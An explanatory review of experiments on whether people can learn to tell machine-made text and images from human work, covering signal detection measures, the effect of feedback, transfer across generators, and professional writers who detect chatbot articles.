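# Can people learn to spot machine-made text and images, and does the skill last when the models change?

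## How skill at spotting machine-made work is measured

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound and video that often appear without a label in student essays, news feeds, profile photographs and online bookshops. Since at least 2019, researchers have tested whether people can tell this output from human work. The judge is the person who decides whether a piece of work is machine-made, or how good it is, and the generator is the AI model that produced it. Judges include teachers marking homework, picture editors, intelligence analysts, and workers whom AI companies pay to score their models' answers. The companies then train the models on those scores.

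Most people start out poor at spotting machine-made work, and many experiments have tried to teach the skill. It is hard to tell whether the teaching worked, because people can catch more fakes after a course simply by becoming suspicious of everything, including real photographs. They may also have learned to spot a flaw that next year's generators will not have. Researchers can tell these outcomes apart only if they chose a suitable test and kept the right counts.

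### What the judge has to do

In the simplest task, the judge looks at one item and says whether a person or a machine made it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 people 20 portraits each, one at a time, with two buttons marked REAL and AI. Half of the portraits were photographs, so guessing would get 50% right. That figure depends on the mix of items, because if nine in ten were human-made, a judge could score 90% by answering "human" every time.

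Another format puts a human item next to a machine item, and the judge picks one. Chance is again 50%, or 1/m when there are m items and one right answer, as Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) used text pairs in *Beyond pass or fail*. Readers saw a short story about deception, irony or misunderstanding, then two responses to it, one from a person and one from an OpenAI GPT model.

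When people compare a real image with a synthetic one, a general tendency to suspect fakes doesn't affect their scores. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), who tested faces both singly and in pairs for *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, point out that one face in each pair is always synthetic and the judge always has to call one of them "not real". A habit of picking the left-hand picture can still affect the results, as can a bad rule of thumb. In *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, de Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues showed 255 people pairs of images of cars or buildings, one real and the other from the commercial generator Midjourney. When the real one looked futuristic and the generated one ordinary, people got only 55% right. They seem to have taken futuristic design as a sign of artificiality.

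Much real text has a human opening and a machine continuation, and Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) built a game around such text in *Real or Fake Text?*. The player reads a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. A human wrote the first sentence, but a language model may take over at some point and write the rest. The player tries to stop at the first machine-written sentence, which random guessing finds 10% of the time. An exact answer earns five points, the player loses a point for each sentence they are late, and stopping too early earns nothing. A random guesser averages 1.31 points a round. Some students found that they could earn points without effort by always waiting for the last sentence (about 1.5 a round, on a simple count). Dugan and colleagues filtered out rounds that looked like the result of this strategy.

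### Hits, false alarms and suspicion

When a judge sees one item at a time, the hit rate is the share of machine-made items that the judge labels machine-made. The false-alarm rate is the share of human-made or real items that the judge labels machine-made. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge who labels everything machine-made has a hit rate of 100%.

When a test has equal numbers of machine-made and human-made items, accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between two rates: the share of machine-made items that a judge labels machine-made, and the share of human-made items given the same label. Accuracy therefore stays the same if both rates rise by the same amount. It also falls when a capable judge strongly favours one answer. To separate skill from this bias, psychologists use signal detection theory, which they first applied to the perception of faint signals and later to medical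 diagnosis, lie detection and jury verdicts.

Signal detection theory, as Stanislaw and Todorov describe it, can be applied to spotting machine-made work by assuming that every item arouses some suspicion in the judge. Machine-made items arouse more on average, but the amounts vary, so the two kinds of item form two overlapping bell curves. The judge answers "machine" whenever suspicion exceeds a threshold. The curves are further apart for a more skilled judge, while a judge who has only become more suspicious has the same curves and a lower threshold.

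Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the point where the curves cross.

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Z(84%) is about 1, because the point with 84% of the curve to its left lies about one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) above the middle. Z(50%) is 0, because half the curve lies below the middle, and Z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot separate the two kinds of item. A c of 0 means that the judge favors neither answer, a negative c means that the judge leans toward saying "machine-made", and a positive c means that the judge leans away from it. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which swaps the meanings of negative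 and positive values.

Suppose that a judge takes a course and the counts change as follows.

| | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 50% |
| Z(hit rate) | 0.253 | 0.842 |
| Z(false-alarm rate) | −0.524 | 0.000 |
| Accuracy, equal numbers of each kind | 65% | 65% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Criterion, c | 0.14 | −0.42 |

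The course's organisers could truthfully report that the judge now catches 80% of machine-made work, up from 60%, but most of that rise comes from the judge becoming more suspicious, which c measures. Skill, which d′ measures, has hardly changed, and the change is too small to distinguish from noise in a test of a few dozen items.

Outside the laboratory, the change may do harm. A teacher with these rates might check 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written. Before the course, the teacher would catch 30 of the 50 and wrongly accuse 285 honest students. Afterwards, the teacher would catch 40 and wrongly accuse 475. Accuracy across all the essays would fall from about 70% to about 52%, although accuracy on the balanced test did not change.

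High sensitivity can also go together with a strong leaning, and a clear case comes from an AI model that took a test designed for people. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave 198 of Kim and Kim's portraits to 19 AI models that accept images. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 labelled all 132 generated portraits correctly, and it also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI. Its d′ was 3.41, against 2.33 for people in their twenties, but its c was −0.97 where the people sat close to zero. The result was a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, practically the same as the young adults' 88.5%. With no leaning, a d′ of 3.41 corresponds to about 96%. (Z of 100% is infinite, so researchers adjust perfect scores slightly before they calculate. A common method adds half a hit and half a false alarm to the counts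 and one item to each total.)

Sensitivity can also fall below zero. The untrained members of the public whom Gray and colleagues recruited online averaged −0.49 on single faces, so they called real faces artificial more often than they did synthetic ones. This value was well outside the range that chance can produce in small samples. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, explains that a leaning towards "human" cannot be the cause, because it moves the threshold equally for every item. A judge who does worse than chance must be taking some signs of synthetic work as signs of human work, or the reverse. Readers of text also rely on misleading cues. Laubrock mentions the plausible but wrong belief that first-person pronouns and references to personal experience mark a human author.

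d′ is independent of the judge's leaning only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal width particularly suspect, and it can't be tested with plain yes-or-no answers. The small rise from 0.78 to 0.84 in the example might therefore come from the changed threshold.

Scores from different test formats need converting before they can be compared. A judge with a d′ of 0.78 and no bias toward either answer gets 65% of single items right but about 71% of pairs, because a pair provides two pieces of evidence instead of one. An experiment that tested people on single images before training and on pairs afterwards would therefore show an improvement even if they had learned nothing.

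### Transfer, forgetting and obsolescence

Someone who practises on a set of pictures may learn little more than to recognise those pictures. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, guarded against this by testing people on different images before and after their course. Success on such a test is called transfer to new items, where the examples are new but the generator and the kind of work stay the same.

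Transfer to a new generator is a harder test. Kim and Kim warn that cues which worked on generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators, may not work on later systems. A skill might also transfer to a new kind of work, such as from faces to street scenes or from news articles to chat messages. This kind of transfer can fail badly, at least in machines. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of human and machine-written news to a language model's training. The model got better at classifying newspaper and textbook passages, but its answers on chat messages were reversed. People may not behave the same way, but a good result on one kind of work is not evidence of skill at another, which has to be tested separately.

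Judges can lose skill over time through forgetting or obsolescence. Forgetting means they no longer remember or apply what they learned. Obsolescence means new generators no longer produce the tells (surface features that give away machine origin) that judges learned to spot. A refresher course would help with forgetting but not with obsolescence, because it would only remind people of the old tells.

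Guo and colleagues inspected 100 faces from each of five generators. Among the faces with earrings, the left and right earrings didn't match in more than half of those from each of three GAN-based generators, and in between 20% and 50% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a 2024 model. They found no mismatched earrings in the faces from GPT-5's image tool, so knowing to check for them would not help a judge spot a GPT-5 portrait.

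Researchers can measure forgetting by retesting the same judges months later on work from the old generator, and obsolescence by giving work from a new generator to judges whose memory is still fresh. If a follow-up changes both the date and the generator, researchers cannot tell which caused a fall in scores. Guo and colleagues kept the generator fixed when they invited their participants back after five months. Those who returned repeated the earlier test with the same images and then judged 20 new ones, which is useful because people might remember individual pictures. A fall in scores at the follow-up would point to forgetting, but the design does not test obsolescence.

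A tell can also weaken while plenty of other evidence remains. Zhao and colleagues fitted a statistical model to measurable features of the responses in their study, such as length, typing errors and punctuation. The statistical model told human responses from GPT-4's with 98.3% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%. Human readers' performance declined far more. When they had to pick out the AI response, their d′ fell from 1.36 with GPT-4 to 0.77 with GPT-5. Readers had relied heavily on length with GPT-4, whose responses were longer than people's, but that difference was much smaller with GPT-5. Punctuation and the absence of typing errors still distinguished GPT-5's responses, but readers made only modest use of them. The readers had not been trained, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation for the decline.

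### Tells and quality signals

A tell is evidence of where a piece of work came from, while a quality signal, such as a correct step in a proof or an accurate fact, is evidence of whether the work is good. People confuse the two partly because the same feature can sometimes be both.

Dugan and colleagues describe a recipe in which one step says to mix in cream, although the ingredient list has none. Players of their game could use the contradiction to recognize the text as machine-written. It is also a sign of poor quality, because leaving out an ingredient is a fault in a recipe, whichever person or model wrote it. If every sauce in a cookbook is "vibrant", a reader may rightly suspect a language model, but the repeated adjective doesn't make the recipes any worse to cook from, and the next version of the model may drop it.

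In pictures, the equivalent of a tell is usually an artefact, a visible rendering error such as a malformed earring or a hand with too many fingers. What counts as quality depends on the picture's purpose, and for a news picture it is chiefly whether the scene is true. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from December 2025, when somebody posted an AI-generated image of severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster after a minor earthquake in England. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, and 32 services ran late. A warped railing in the image would have been a tell, but only indirect evidence of whether the bridge was safe, which is what Network Rail needed to know. A genuine photograph of a different broken bridge, wrongly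 captioned, would be just as false and contain no artefacts.

Judgements of origin and quality can even conflict. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper on suspicious readers in online bookshops, cites an experiment in which people identified AI-generated poetry with 46.6% accuracy, slightly below chance, and rated the machine's poems above the human ones for rhythm and beauty. A judge may give a poem the same low score for being dull as for looking machine-made, so the score alone doesn't show which reason applied.

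### Where untrained people stood in 2024

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) was the fullest summary of untrained performance at that date. It is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, and covers 56 papers with 86,155 participants, found through searches in June and October 2024. It defines deepfakes as AI-generated media designed to look real, including written text.

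| Medium | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Number of results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% | 15 |
| Images | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% | 18 |
| Video | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% | 26 |
| Audio | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% | 8 |
| All media | 55.54% | 48.87–62.10% | 67 |

All of the intervals include 50%, so Diel and colleagues concluded that people did not perform significantly above chance. The preprint, titled *As good as chance*, reported the same figures. The average d′ also did not differ significantly from zero. A separate calculation from odds ratios put the chance of detecting a deepfake at only 39%. That figure and the overall accuracy of about 55% may both be right if people tend to accept items as real, since they would then miss many fakes but still do well on genuine items.

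The wide interval for text, from 37% to 66%, is compatible with pure guessing, but a mixture of easy and hard tests would also be expected to produce it, so it does not show that every reader of every generator's text was guessing. The evidence on still faces has since become somewhat firmer. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, which this time was reliably above chance. People did better on real faces than on fake ones, and the results again varied widely from study to study.

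Individual experiments can differ widely from these averages. Kim and Kim's participants, with no training beyond four practice portraits, got 85.2% right on images that two leading generators had produced in July 2025. Kim and colleagues suggest that the task was unusually clean, with one well-framed portrait at a time and equal numbers of real and generated images. They also suggest that people may have learned to recognize generated images through everyday exposure, though they could not test this with their data. The participants were volunteers who found the experiment largely through online sharing, and their accuracy differed greatly by age, at about 88% for people in their twenties and 66% for those in their sixties. The 2024 averages describe the generators and the public of that time, and both have changed since.

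Diel and colleagues also pooled 15 results from attempts to improve detection and found an average accuracy of 65.14% (interval 55.21% to 74.46%). This is above chance, but the pool combines feedback (telling judges after each answer whether they were right) with help from AI detectors and "caricatures" that exaggerate a fake's distortions. A person who does better with a detector's help has not necessarily learned anything. Somoray and colleagues (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, reviewed the same kind of attempts without averaging the results, which they called mixed. The training experiments therefore need to be examined individually to judge whether people can learn the skill.

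## Practice on machine-written text, with and without feedback

Feedback after each guess could matter a good deal when people practise spotting machine-written text. Without it, a reader can keep a wrong idea of how machines write, however many examples they see. Early experiments combined feedback with explanations, rewards and different amounts of practice, so they only partly show how much the feedback itself helps.

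### Two early attempts

Around 2020, researchers who built language models often paid members of the public to rate the output. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such raters could still tell machine-written text from human-written text. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each read five passages of a little over 100 words. The passages were stories, local news articles or recipes. People had written some of them, and the rest came from GPT-2 or GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released in 2019 and 2020. Untrained workers got 57.9% right when the machine text came from GPT-2 and 49.9% when it came from GPT-3, which is no better than guessing.

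In a sample of 150 explanations that workers gave for their answers in the GPT-3 task, remarks about form, such as spelling, grammar and tone, were nearly twice as common as remarks about content. One worker wrote, "Usually AI has terrible grammer [sic] and messes up." GPT-3 wrote fluently, so bad grammar was a poor clue. Workers also disagreed about whether spelling mistakes pointed to a machine or a person.

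Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new workers, with 390 people in each group, and tested all of them on GPT-3 and human text. The first group read instructions that told them to look for repetition and factual errors and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. The second group practised on three example passages, and after each guess saw the correct answer and a short explanation of the clues in the passage. The third group saw three pairs of passages, each with one human and one machine-written passage from the same opening. They guessed which one the machine wrote, then saw the answer and an explanation.

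| Training | Accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 35% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 50% | 45% | 53% |

The hit rates and the "definitely" column are averages over the three genres. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the share of passages that workers called human, assuming that half of the passages were written by people.

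Only the training with examples produced a significant improvement overall. The gains were 8.6 percentage points for stories, 6.2 for recipes and 1.9 for news, but none of these was significant on its own. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples may have helped most with stories because they countered the belief that machines can't be creative.

The comparison group's hit rate rose mostly because the group became more suspicious, since its false-alarm rate also rose by ten points. The examples group did gain a little skill, as its sensitivity (d′) rose from roughly zero to about 0.27, which is still very low. Its confidence grew much more than its accuracy, with the share of "definitely" answers rising by about 15 points and accuracy by five.

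The examples did change what people looked at. Remarks about content rose from 25% to 50% of the total, and remarks about form fell from 47% to 33%. Content is a better place than form to look for a fluent model's errors, but three practice passages were apparently too few to produce many more correct answers.

People got far more practice in *Real or Fake Text?*, the game in which players look for the first machine-written sentence in a passage. Dugan and colleagues analysed 21,646 rounds, mostly with text from GPT-2. Players picked exactly the right sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. All players got feedback after every round, when they saw whether a person or a machine had written each sentence.

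The players were students in two sections of an artificial intelligence course at the University of Pennsylvania. One section got basic instructions and a fixed amount of extra credit for 30 minutes of play. The other got a detailed guide, with a list of typical model errors, annotated examples and tips, and its extra credit depended on points won. Students in this section needed 500 points for full credit, or roughly 230 rounds at the section's average score.

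Scores rose with practice in the section that had the guide and the incentive (ρ = 0.42, where 1 would mean a perfectly steady rise and 0 no trend), but not in the other section (ρ = −0.06). Overall, the first section scored modestly higher, with 2.13 points a round against 1.97. Random guessing would earn 1.31.

Every student who received the guide also had an incentive to try harder. These students also played far more, averaging 148 rounds each against 46. The improvement could have come from the guide, the incentive, the extra rounds or some combination. Dugan and colleagues found that, of the questions on their exit survey, whether a player had read the guide best predicted the player's score, but the correlation was very slight. Students who choose to read a guide may also be more careful players. Separating the effects of the guide and the incentive would require one group with only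 the guide and another with only the incentive, with everyone playing the same number of rounds.

The first section's scores are still informative, because its members saw the true answer after every round and did not improve, at least over 46 rounds. They had little reason to study the answers, though, since doing so did not affect their credit.

The game also recorded why players thought a sentence was machine-written. Players who blamed bad grammar averaged 1.78 points, the lowest score for any reason. Those who cited a failure of common sense, an irrelevant sentence or a contradiction of earlier sentences averaged more than 2.5. Expecting machines to make grammatical mistakes therefore misled people reading GPT-2 text, as it did the Mechanical Turk workers reading GPT-3.

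### A randomised trial of feedback

A Czech experiment by Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, came closer to isolating the effect of feedback. The researchers used a collection of human-written Czech texts, ranging from blogs and fiction to transcribed speech. They gave the first 500 words of each text to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and asked it to continue in the same style. They then took a passage of about 100 words from the continuation and another from the rest of the original. This gave 672 pairs of passages similar in topic and style.

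The participants were 254 native Czech speakers with an average age of 24, mostly from a university laboratory's pool of volunteers and students. Each saw 20 pairs of passages, of which 17 were scored and three were attention checks. For each pair, participants chose which passage was easier to read and which one a human had written, then rated their confidence in the second answer from 1 to 7.

The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. After every pair, one group learned whether the answer was right and saw both passages again with labels showing which was which. The other group got its results only at the end. Neither group received any explanation or advice about what to look for.

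| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 65.1% (62.4–67.8%) | 55.4% (52.0–58.7%) |
| Change in odds of a correct answer, per trial | +5.4% | −1.2%, not significant |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Change in odds, per step of confidence | +9%, not significant | −13% |

Because the passages came in pairs, the ten-point difference can't come from greater suspicion of text in general. It also shows that the skill transfers to new items, since participants kept seeing new pairs in many genres.

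The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 60% accuracy corresponds to odds of 1.5. In the feedback group, the odds rose by about 5% with each trial. Over 16 further trials, this compounds to multiply the odds by about 2.3, which would take someone who starts at 55% accuracy to about 74%. Using the ends of the 95% interval instead gives a wide range, from about 65% to 81%.

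The actual scores varied a lot from trial to trial. Milička and colleagues warn that a steep early rise in the feedback group may be noise, although that group was consistently ahead in the second half of the experiment. In the group without feedback, practice had no measurable effect on scores. Several people in that group were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a rule that led them to the wrong answer. The feedback group had no such cluster, presumably because people dropped a bad rule once they saw it fail.

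### Which beliefs the feedback corrected

The most damaging rule was to assume that the easier passage to read was the human one. Participants tended to make this assumption, but they found GPT-4o's passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Anyone who always followed the rule would therefore have been right in only about 30% of pairs.

Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when the human passage seemed easier to read as when the machine's did. With feedback the ratio was 3.4, so people relied less on the assumption that human text is easier to read, but had not given it up. A participant who always named the easier passage as the machine's would have scored about 70%, which is better than the feedback group's average.

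This rule would work poorly if judges also used it to score quality. Ease of reading is usually a merit, and a judge who had learned to associate it with machines might give clear writing lower scores.

Feedback also seems to have affected beliefs about style. Milička and colleagues compared the passages in each pair on eight linguistic dimensions used to describe Czech texts. People without feedback did better when GPT-4o's passage was more "static" than the human one (with more nouns and fewer verbs), more formal and prepared, more tightly connected, or spread over more topics. These readers apparently expected a machine to write like an official report and a person to write like someone telling a story. This expectation helped them when GPT-4o's passage fitted it, but misled them when a person wrote stiffly or the model wrote in a lively way. In the feedback group, none of these four features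 had a significant effect.

However, the researchers analysed the two groups separately, and an effect can be significant in only one group even when it is about the same size in both. For formal, prepared style, the two estimates were nearly equal (−0.33 without feedback and −0.28 with it, in log odds). When the published estimates are compared directly, the groups do not clearly differ on any of the four style features. They differ on readability by more than chance would easily explain, and more clearly still on confidence and on improvement over trials. The evidence that feedback weakened the belief about readability is therefore stronger than the evidence that it weakened stereotypes of style.

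Among people who got no feedback, accuracy fell as confidence rose. When they chose 7, the highest confidence rating, they were right less than half the time, probably because they felt most certain when a passage closely matched a wrong belief. People who got feedback did far better when they chose 7. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, but with feedback, higher confidence no longer went with lower accuracy. Accuracy in the feedback group tended to rise with confidence, but this trend was not statistically significant after accounting for other factors, so feedback may not have made confidence a reliable guide.

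In the group without feedback, people did better if they had agreed, before the experiment, that AI produces grammatically correct text. The researchers tested nine such attitudes in each group and found no overall pattern, so this result could be a fluke. It does fit the earlier trouble with grammar in GPT-2 and GPT-3 text.

How often people used AI in daily life did not predict their accuracy in either group, although professional writers who use chatbots every day did well in a study that gave them no feedback. The Czech participants rated only how often they used language models, so someone who asks for a recipe each evening could give the same answer as someone who edits machine-written prose for a living.

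All the machine text in the trial came from one version of GPT-4o, with one prompt, at the setting that makes a model's output least random. People may have learned to recognize features of machine text in general, or only features of that version's Czech. The trial can't show which, because it included no text from a second model. It also took place in a single session, so it gives no evidence on whether people keep the skill over time.

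### Why feedback has sometimes failed

Feedback had already failed to help in an earlier and larger set of experiments. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether online self-descriptions were written by people or by language models trained to produce them. The descriptions were of the kinds found in professional profiles, dating profiles and host profiles on sites like Airbnb. In the three main experiments, people got between 50% and 52% right.

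For the professional profiles, Jakesch and colleagues told some participants immediately whether each answer was correct, but that group still got only 51.2% right. For the dating profiles, they paid some participants for accuracy, and that group got 51.6% right.

People agreed with one another slightly more often than chance, so their answers were not random. They shared assumptions about how a machine writes, and Jakesch and colleagues compared those assumptions with the texts' actual features. The researchers measured some features with software. For others, they had a separate group of 1,300 crowd workers mark profiles that were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical.

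| Feature of the profile | What readers tended to conclude | What the texts showed |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | Machine | More common in machine text |
| Repetition | Machine | More common in machine text |
| Grammatical problems | Machine | More common in human text |
| Long words and rare word pairs | Machine | More common in human text |
| First person, family topics | Human | No clear difference |

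Two of these beliefs were correct, but people gave them too little weight. The odds that a profile was machine-made were 47% higher if it was repetitive, yet readers were only 8% more likely to call it machine-made. Jakesch and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the misleading features and flagged a profile if at least one in three crowd workers had called it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule classified 58.8% of profiles correctly.

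The researchers also checked that these assumptions drive people's answers, by using them to select machine-written profiles that should look human and showing these to new participants. The participants judged the selected profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by real people. Anyone who knows what readers expect of human writing can exploit those expectations without a better language model.

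Several differences could explain why feedback helped in the Czech trial but not here. Milička and colleagues point out that Jakesch and colleagues say little about what form their feedback took. Telling people only "wrong" after each profile would teach them less than showing them both texts side by side with labels.

The strength of the evidence available to readers probably matters more. Czech readers could have reached about 70% by reversing one mistaken belief, whereas the rule combining the two valid signs in the profiles reached less than 59%. Those signs were also rare. Crowd workers marked 12.7% of machine-written profiles as repetitive and 7.1% of human ones. In ten profiles of each kind, a reader would therefore see about one repetitive machine profile and probably at most one repetitive human one. Feedback on so few cases could hardly teach a reader whether repetition suggests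 a machine or a human writer, let alone how much to rely on that sign.

The profiles may have shown only weak signs of machine writing because of how the researchers generated them. The profile generators were trained on human examples of the same kind of writing, while GPT-4o was a general-purpose chatbot model that was only instructed to match the style. Training a model on one narrow form may leave fewer patterns for a reader to notice. No experiment has varied how the text was generated while keeping the feedback the same, so this explanation remains a guess.

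These results and the game's suggest that feedback works when readers are attentive and there is a fairly strong and frequent sign for them to discover. The players who did not improve may have lacked motivation. In Jakesch's study, there may have been no such sign to find, and paying a separate group for accuracy did not help them.

### Reading without learning the answers

In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 214 people on 500 texts in ten genres. Half the texts were written by people and half by language models. After quality checks, 7,943 judgements remained, about 37 per person. Accuracy was around 59%, and people leaned slightly towards answering "human". Accuracy varied with the genre and the language model, and factual or highly structured texts were easier to judge. People improved by only 0.1–0.2% as they judged more texts, which Kalashnikova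 and colleagues call practically negligible.

The abstract of *TURING* does not mention whether participants were told the right answers, so it is unclear whether the result contradicts the Czech trial. The flat scores agree with those of the Czech group that had no feedback. But if the participants in *TURING* did have feedback, the study would be a serious counterexample, with twice as many judgements per person and a wider range of text than the Czech trial.

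Accuracy levels can't settle the matter. A reader with no bias toward either answer who gets 59% of single texts right would get about 63% of pairs right, because pairs are easier. So these readers did nearly as well as the Czech feedback group and much better than the group without feedback, perhaps because the texts were different. Differences in texts between studies can be as large as the effect of feedback within one, which makes the Czech trial's random assignment especially valuable.

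JudgeGPT, a website where visitors rate news items, offers weaker evidence of learning. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) describes the site as giving immediate feedback and analyses 918 ratings by 154 people. The paper treats a drop in ratings early in each session as a sign that people were getting better at spotting AI text. The drop is hard to interpret because lower ratings mean "more human", so by that definition people were calling the texts human more often as they went on. The study also had no comparison group without feedback.

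*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), a later analysis of the site, reports that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake". These data can't establish that pattern, though it is plausible because people do tire. About 98% of the items were machine-made, so a visitor who became more suspicious of everything would appear to become more accurate at naming the source. The decline also depends on a minority of visitors, because three-quarters of them rated 22 items or fewer. The published counts are also inconsistent. The paper gives 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people who each rated at least five items, which would require at least 5,270 judgements.

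Teachers get more practice with student writing than any experiment could provide, but they seldom learn for certain whether a suspicious essay came from a chatbot. Milička and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Fleckenstein and colleagues, in which novice and experienced teachers judged essays by learners of English and by an AI model. The novices generally could not tell the two apart, whether the essays were good or bad. The experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but could not tell weak ones apart. Both groups were rather overconfident.

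Experience thus helped a little, in one part of the task. The proposed explanation for the rest is that experienced teachers know what a good essay by a learner looks like, and have some idea of how AI usually writes, but don't realise that a model can write badly on request, so they assume a clumsy essay is a student's. Marking more essays would not correct this, because teachers never find out when they have graded a machine-written essay as a weak student's work. Labelled examples that include some deliberately poor machine essays might correct it quickly. The Czech result supports this only indirectly, because its readers were mostly students and its machine text was never made to look weak.

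## Professional writers who use chatbots every day

People who write with a chatbot always know which text came from the model, while teachers seldom do. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that some of these people can identify machine-written articles almost without error, even without training or feedback on their answers.

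The researchers collected 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the *New York Times*, *National Geographic* and *Reader's Digest*. They gave a language model the title, subtitle and approximate length of each article and asked it to write its own version. They divided the resulting 300 articles into five sets of 60, each half human-written and half machine-written. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the machine articles in the first set, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. GPT-4o also wrote those in the third, then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. o1-Pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study, wrote those in the fourth and fifth sets, and for the fifth the researchers told it to make its articles look human.

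Judges saw one article at a time, without its title, so they could not easily match a human article to its machine version. They labelled each article as human or machine-written, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted clues and wrote a paragraph explaining their answer. The articles averaged about 700 words, compared with about 100 in the Czech trial, so the judges had much more evidence to work with. They spent at least five minutes on each article.

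### How the researchers found their experts

Five freelancers hired through Upwork judged the GPT-4o set first. Four of them either hardly used language models or did not use them for writing. They caught 56.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged just over half of the human ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.1, but their confidence averaged 4.0 out of 5. The fifth, an editor who worked with chatbot text every day, got 58 of the 60 articles right.

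The researchers then recruited ten more people like this editor, who had a professional background in writing or editing, often used language models and had edited the models' output. Each recruit first judged five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. The five recruits who got at least four right went on to the rest of the set, where four of them reached the pass mark of 54 out of 60. With the original editor, that made five experts. Two used chatbots daily and three weekly. Four edited or wrote for a living, and the other was a language teacher.

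On the GPT-4o set, the experts averaged 92.7% hits and 3.3% false alarms, a d′ of about 3.3. Luck can't explain this, since a guesser has about a 19% chance of passing the five-article screen but practically no chance of getting 54 out of 60. The average still overstates the experts' skill, because the researchers admitted only people who scored at least 90% on this same set. The other four sets are a fairer test because the experts judged them after qualifying.

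### When the generator changed

The table shows how many of the 30 machine-written articles in each set the experts caught. The number in brackets is how many of the 30 human-written articles they wrongly flagged.

| Judge | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-Pro | o1-Pro, told to sound human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 29 (1) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 29 (2) | 27 (7) |
| Expert 2 | 29 (0) | 24 (9) | 26 (3) | 27 (3) | 26 (3) |
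| Expert 3 | 26 (2) | 30 (0) | 28 (0) | 5 (0) | 0 (1) |
| Expert 4 | 27 (2) | 29 (4) | 30 (3) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) |
| Expert 5 | 28 (0) | 28 (2) | 28 (0) | 28 (0) | 28 (0) |
| Average of the five | 27.8 (1.0) | 28.2 (3.0) | 28.4 (1.2) | 23.8 (1.0) | 22.2 (2.2) |
| Majority vote | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 30 (0) | 29 (0) | 30 (0) |

Expert 2 had used only ChatGPT. This expert wrongly flagged no human articles in the GPT-4o set, but flagged nine of the 30 in the Claude set and missed six of Claude's articles. Expert 2's d′, a measure of how well a judge tells the two kinds of article apart, fell from about 3.8 to 1.3, so the errors weren't only due to greater suspicion. The human articles in the Claude set weren't unusually hard, since the other four experts wrongly flagged only 5% of them. According to Russell and colleagues, the drop occurred because Expert 2 relied more than the others on words that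 models overuse, and didn't know which ones Claude overuses.

But judges do not seem to need experience with a particular model. Three other experts had never used Claude either, and each caught at least 29 of the 30 articles it wrote. Expert 5, the only one who had used it, caught 28.

Expert 3 did well on Claude and on the paraphrased articles, but caught only five of the 30 articles by o1-Pro and none in the last set. o1-Pro often used contractions and colloquial phrases, and Expert 3 took these as signs of a human writer. Expert 3 never mentioned formality when explaining answers for the Claude and paraphrased sets, but did so in two-thirds of the explanations for o1-Pro and 83% of those for the last set. The expert therefore seems to have started using this rule only when a generator wrote informally, and without feedback could not find out that it was wrong. Expert 3 had also qualified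 with 54 correct answers, the lowest score allowed.

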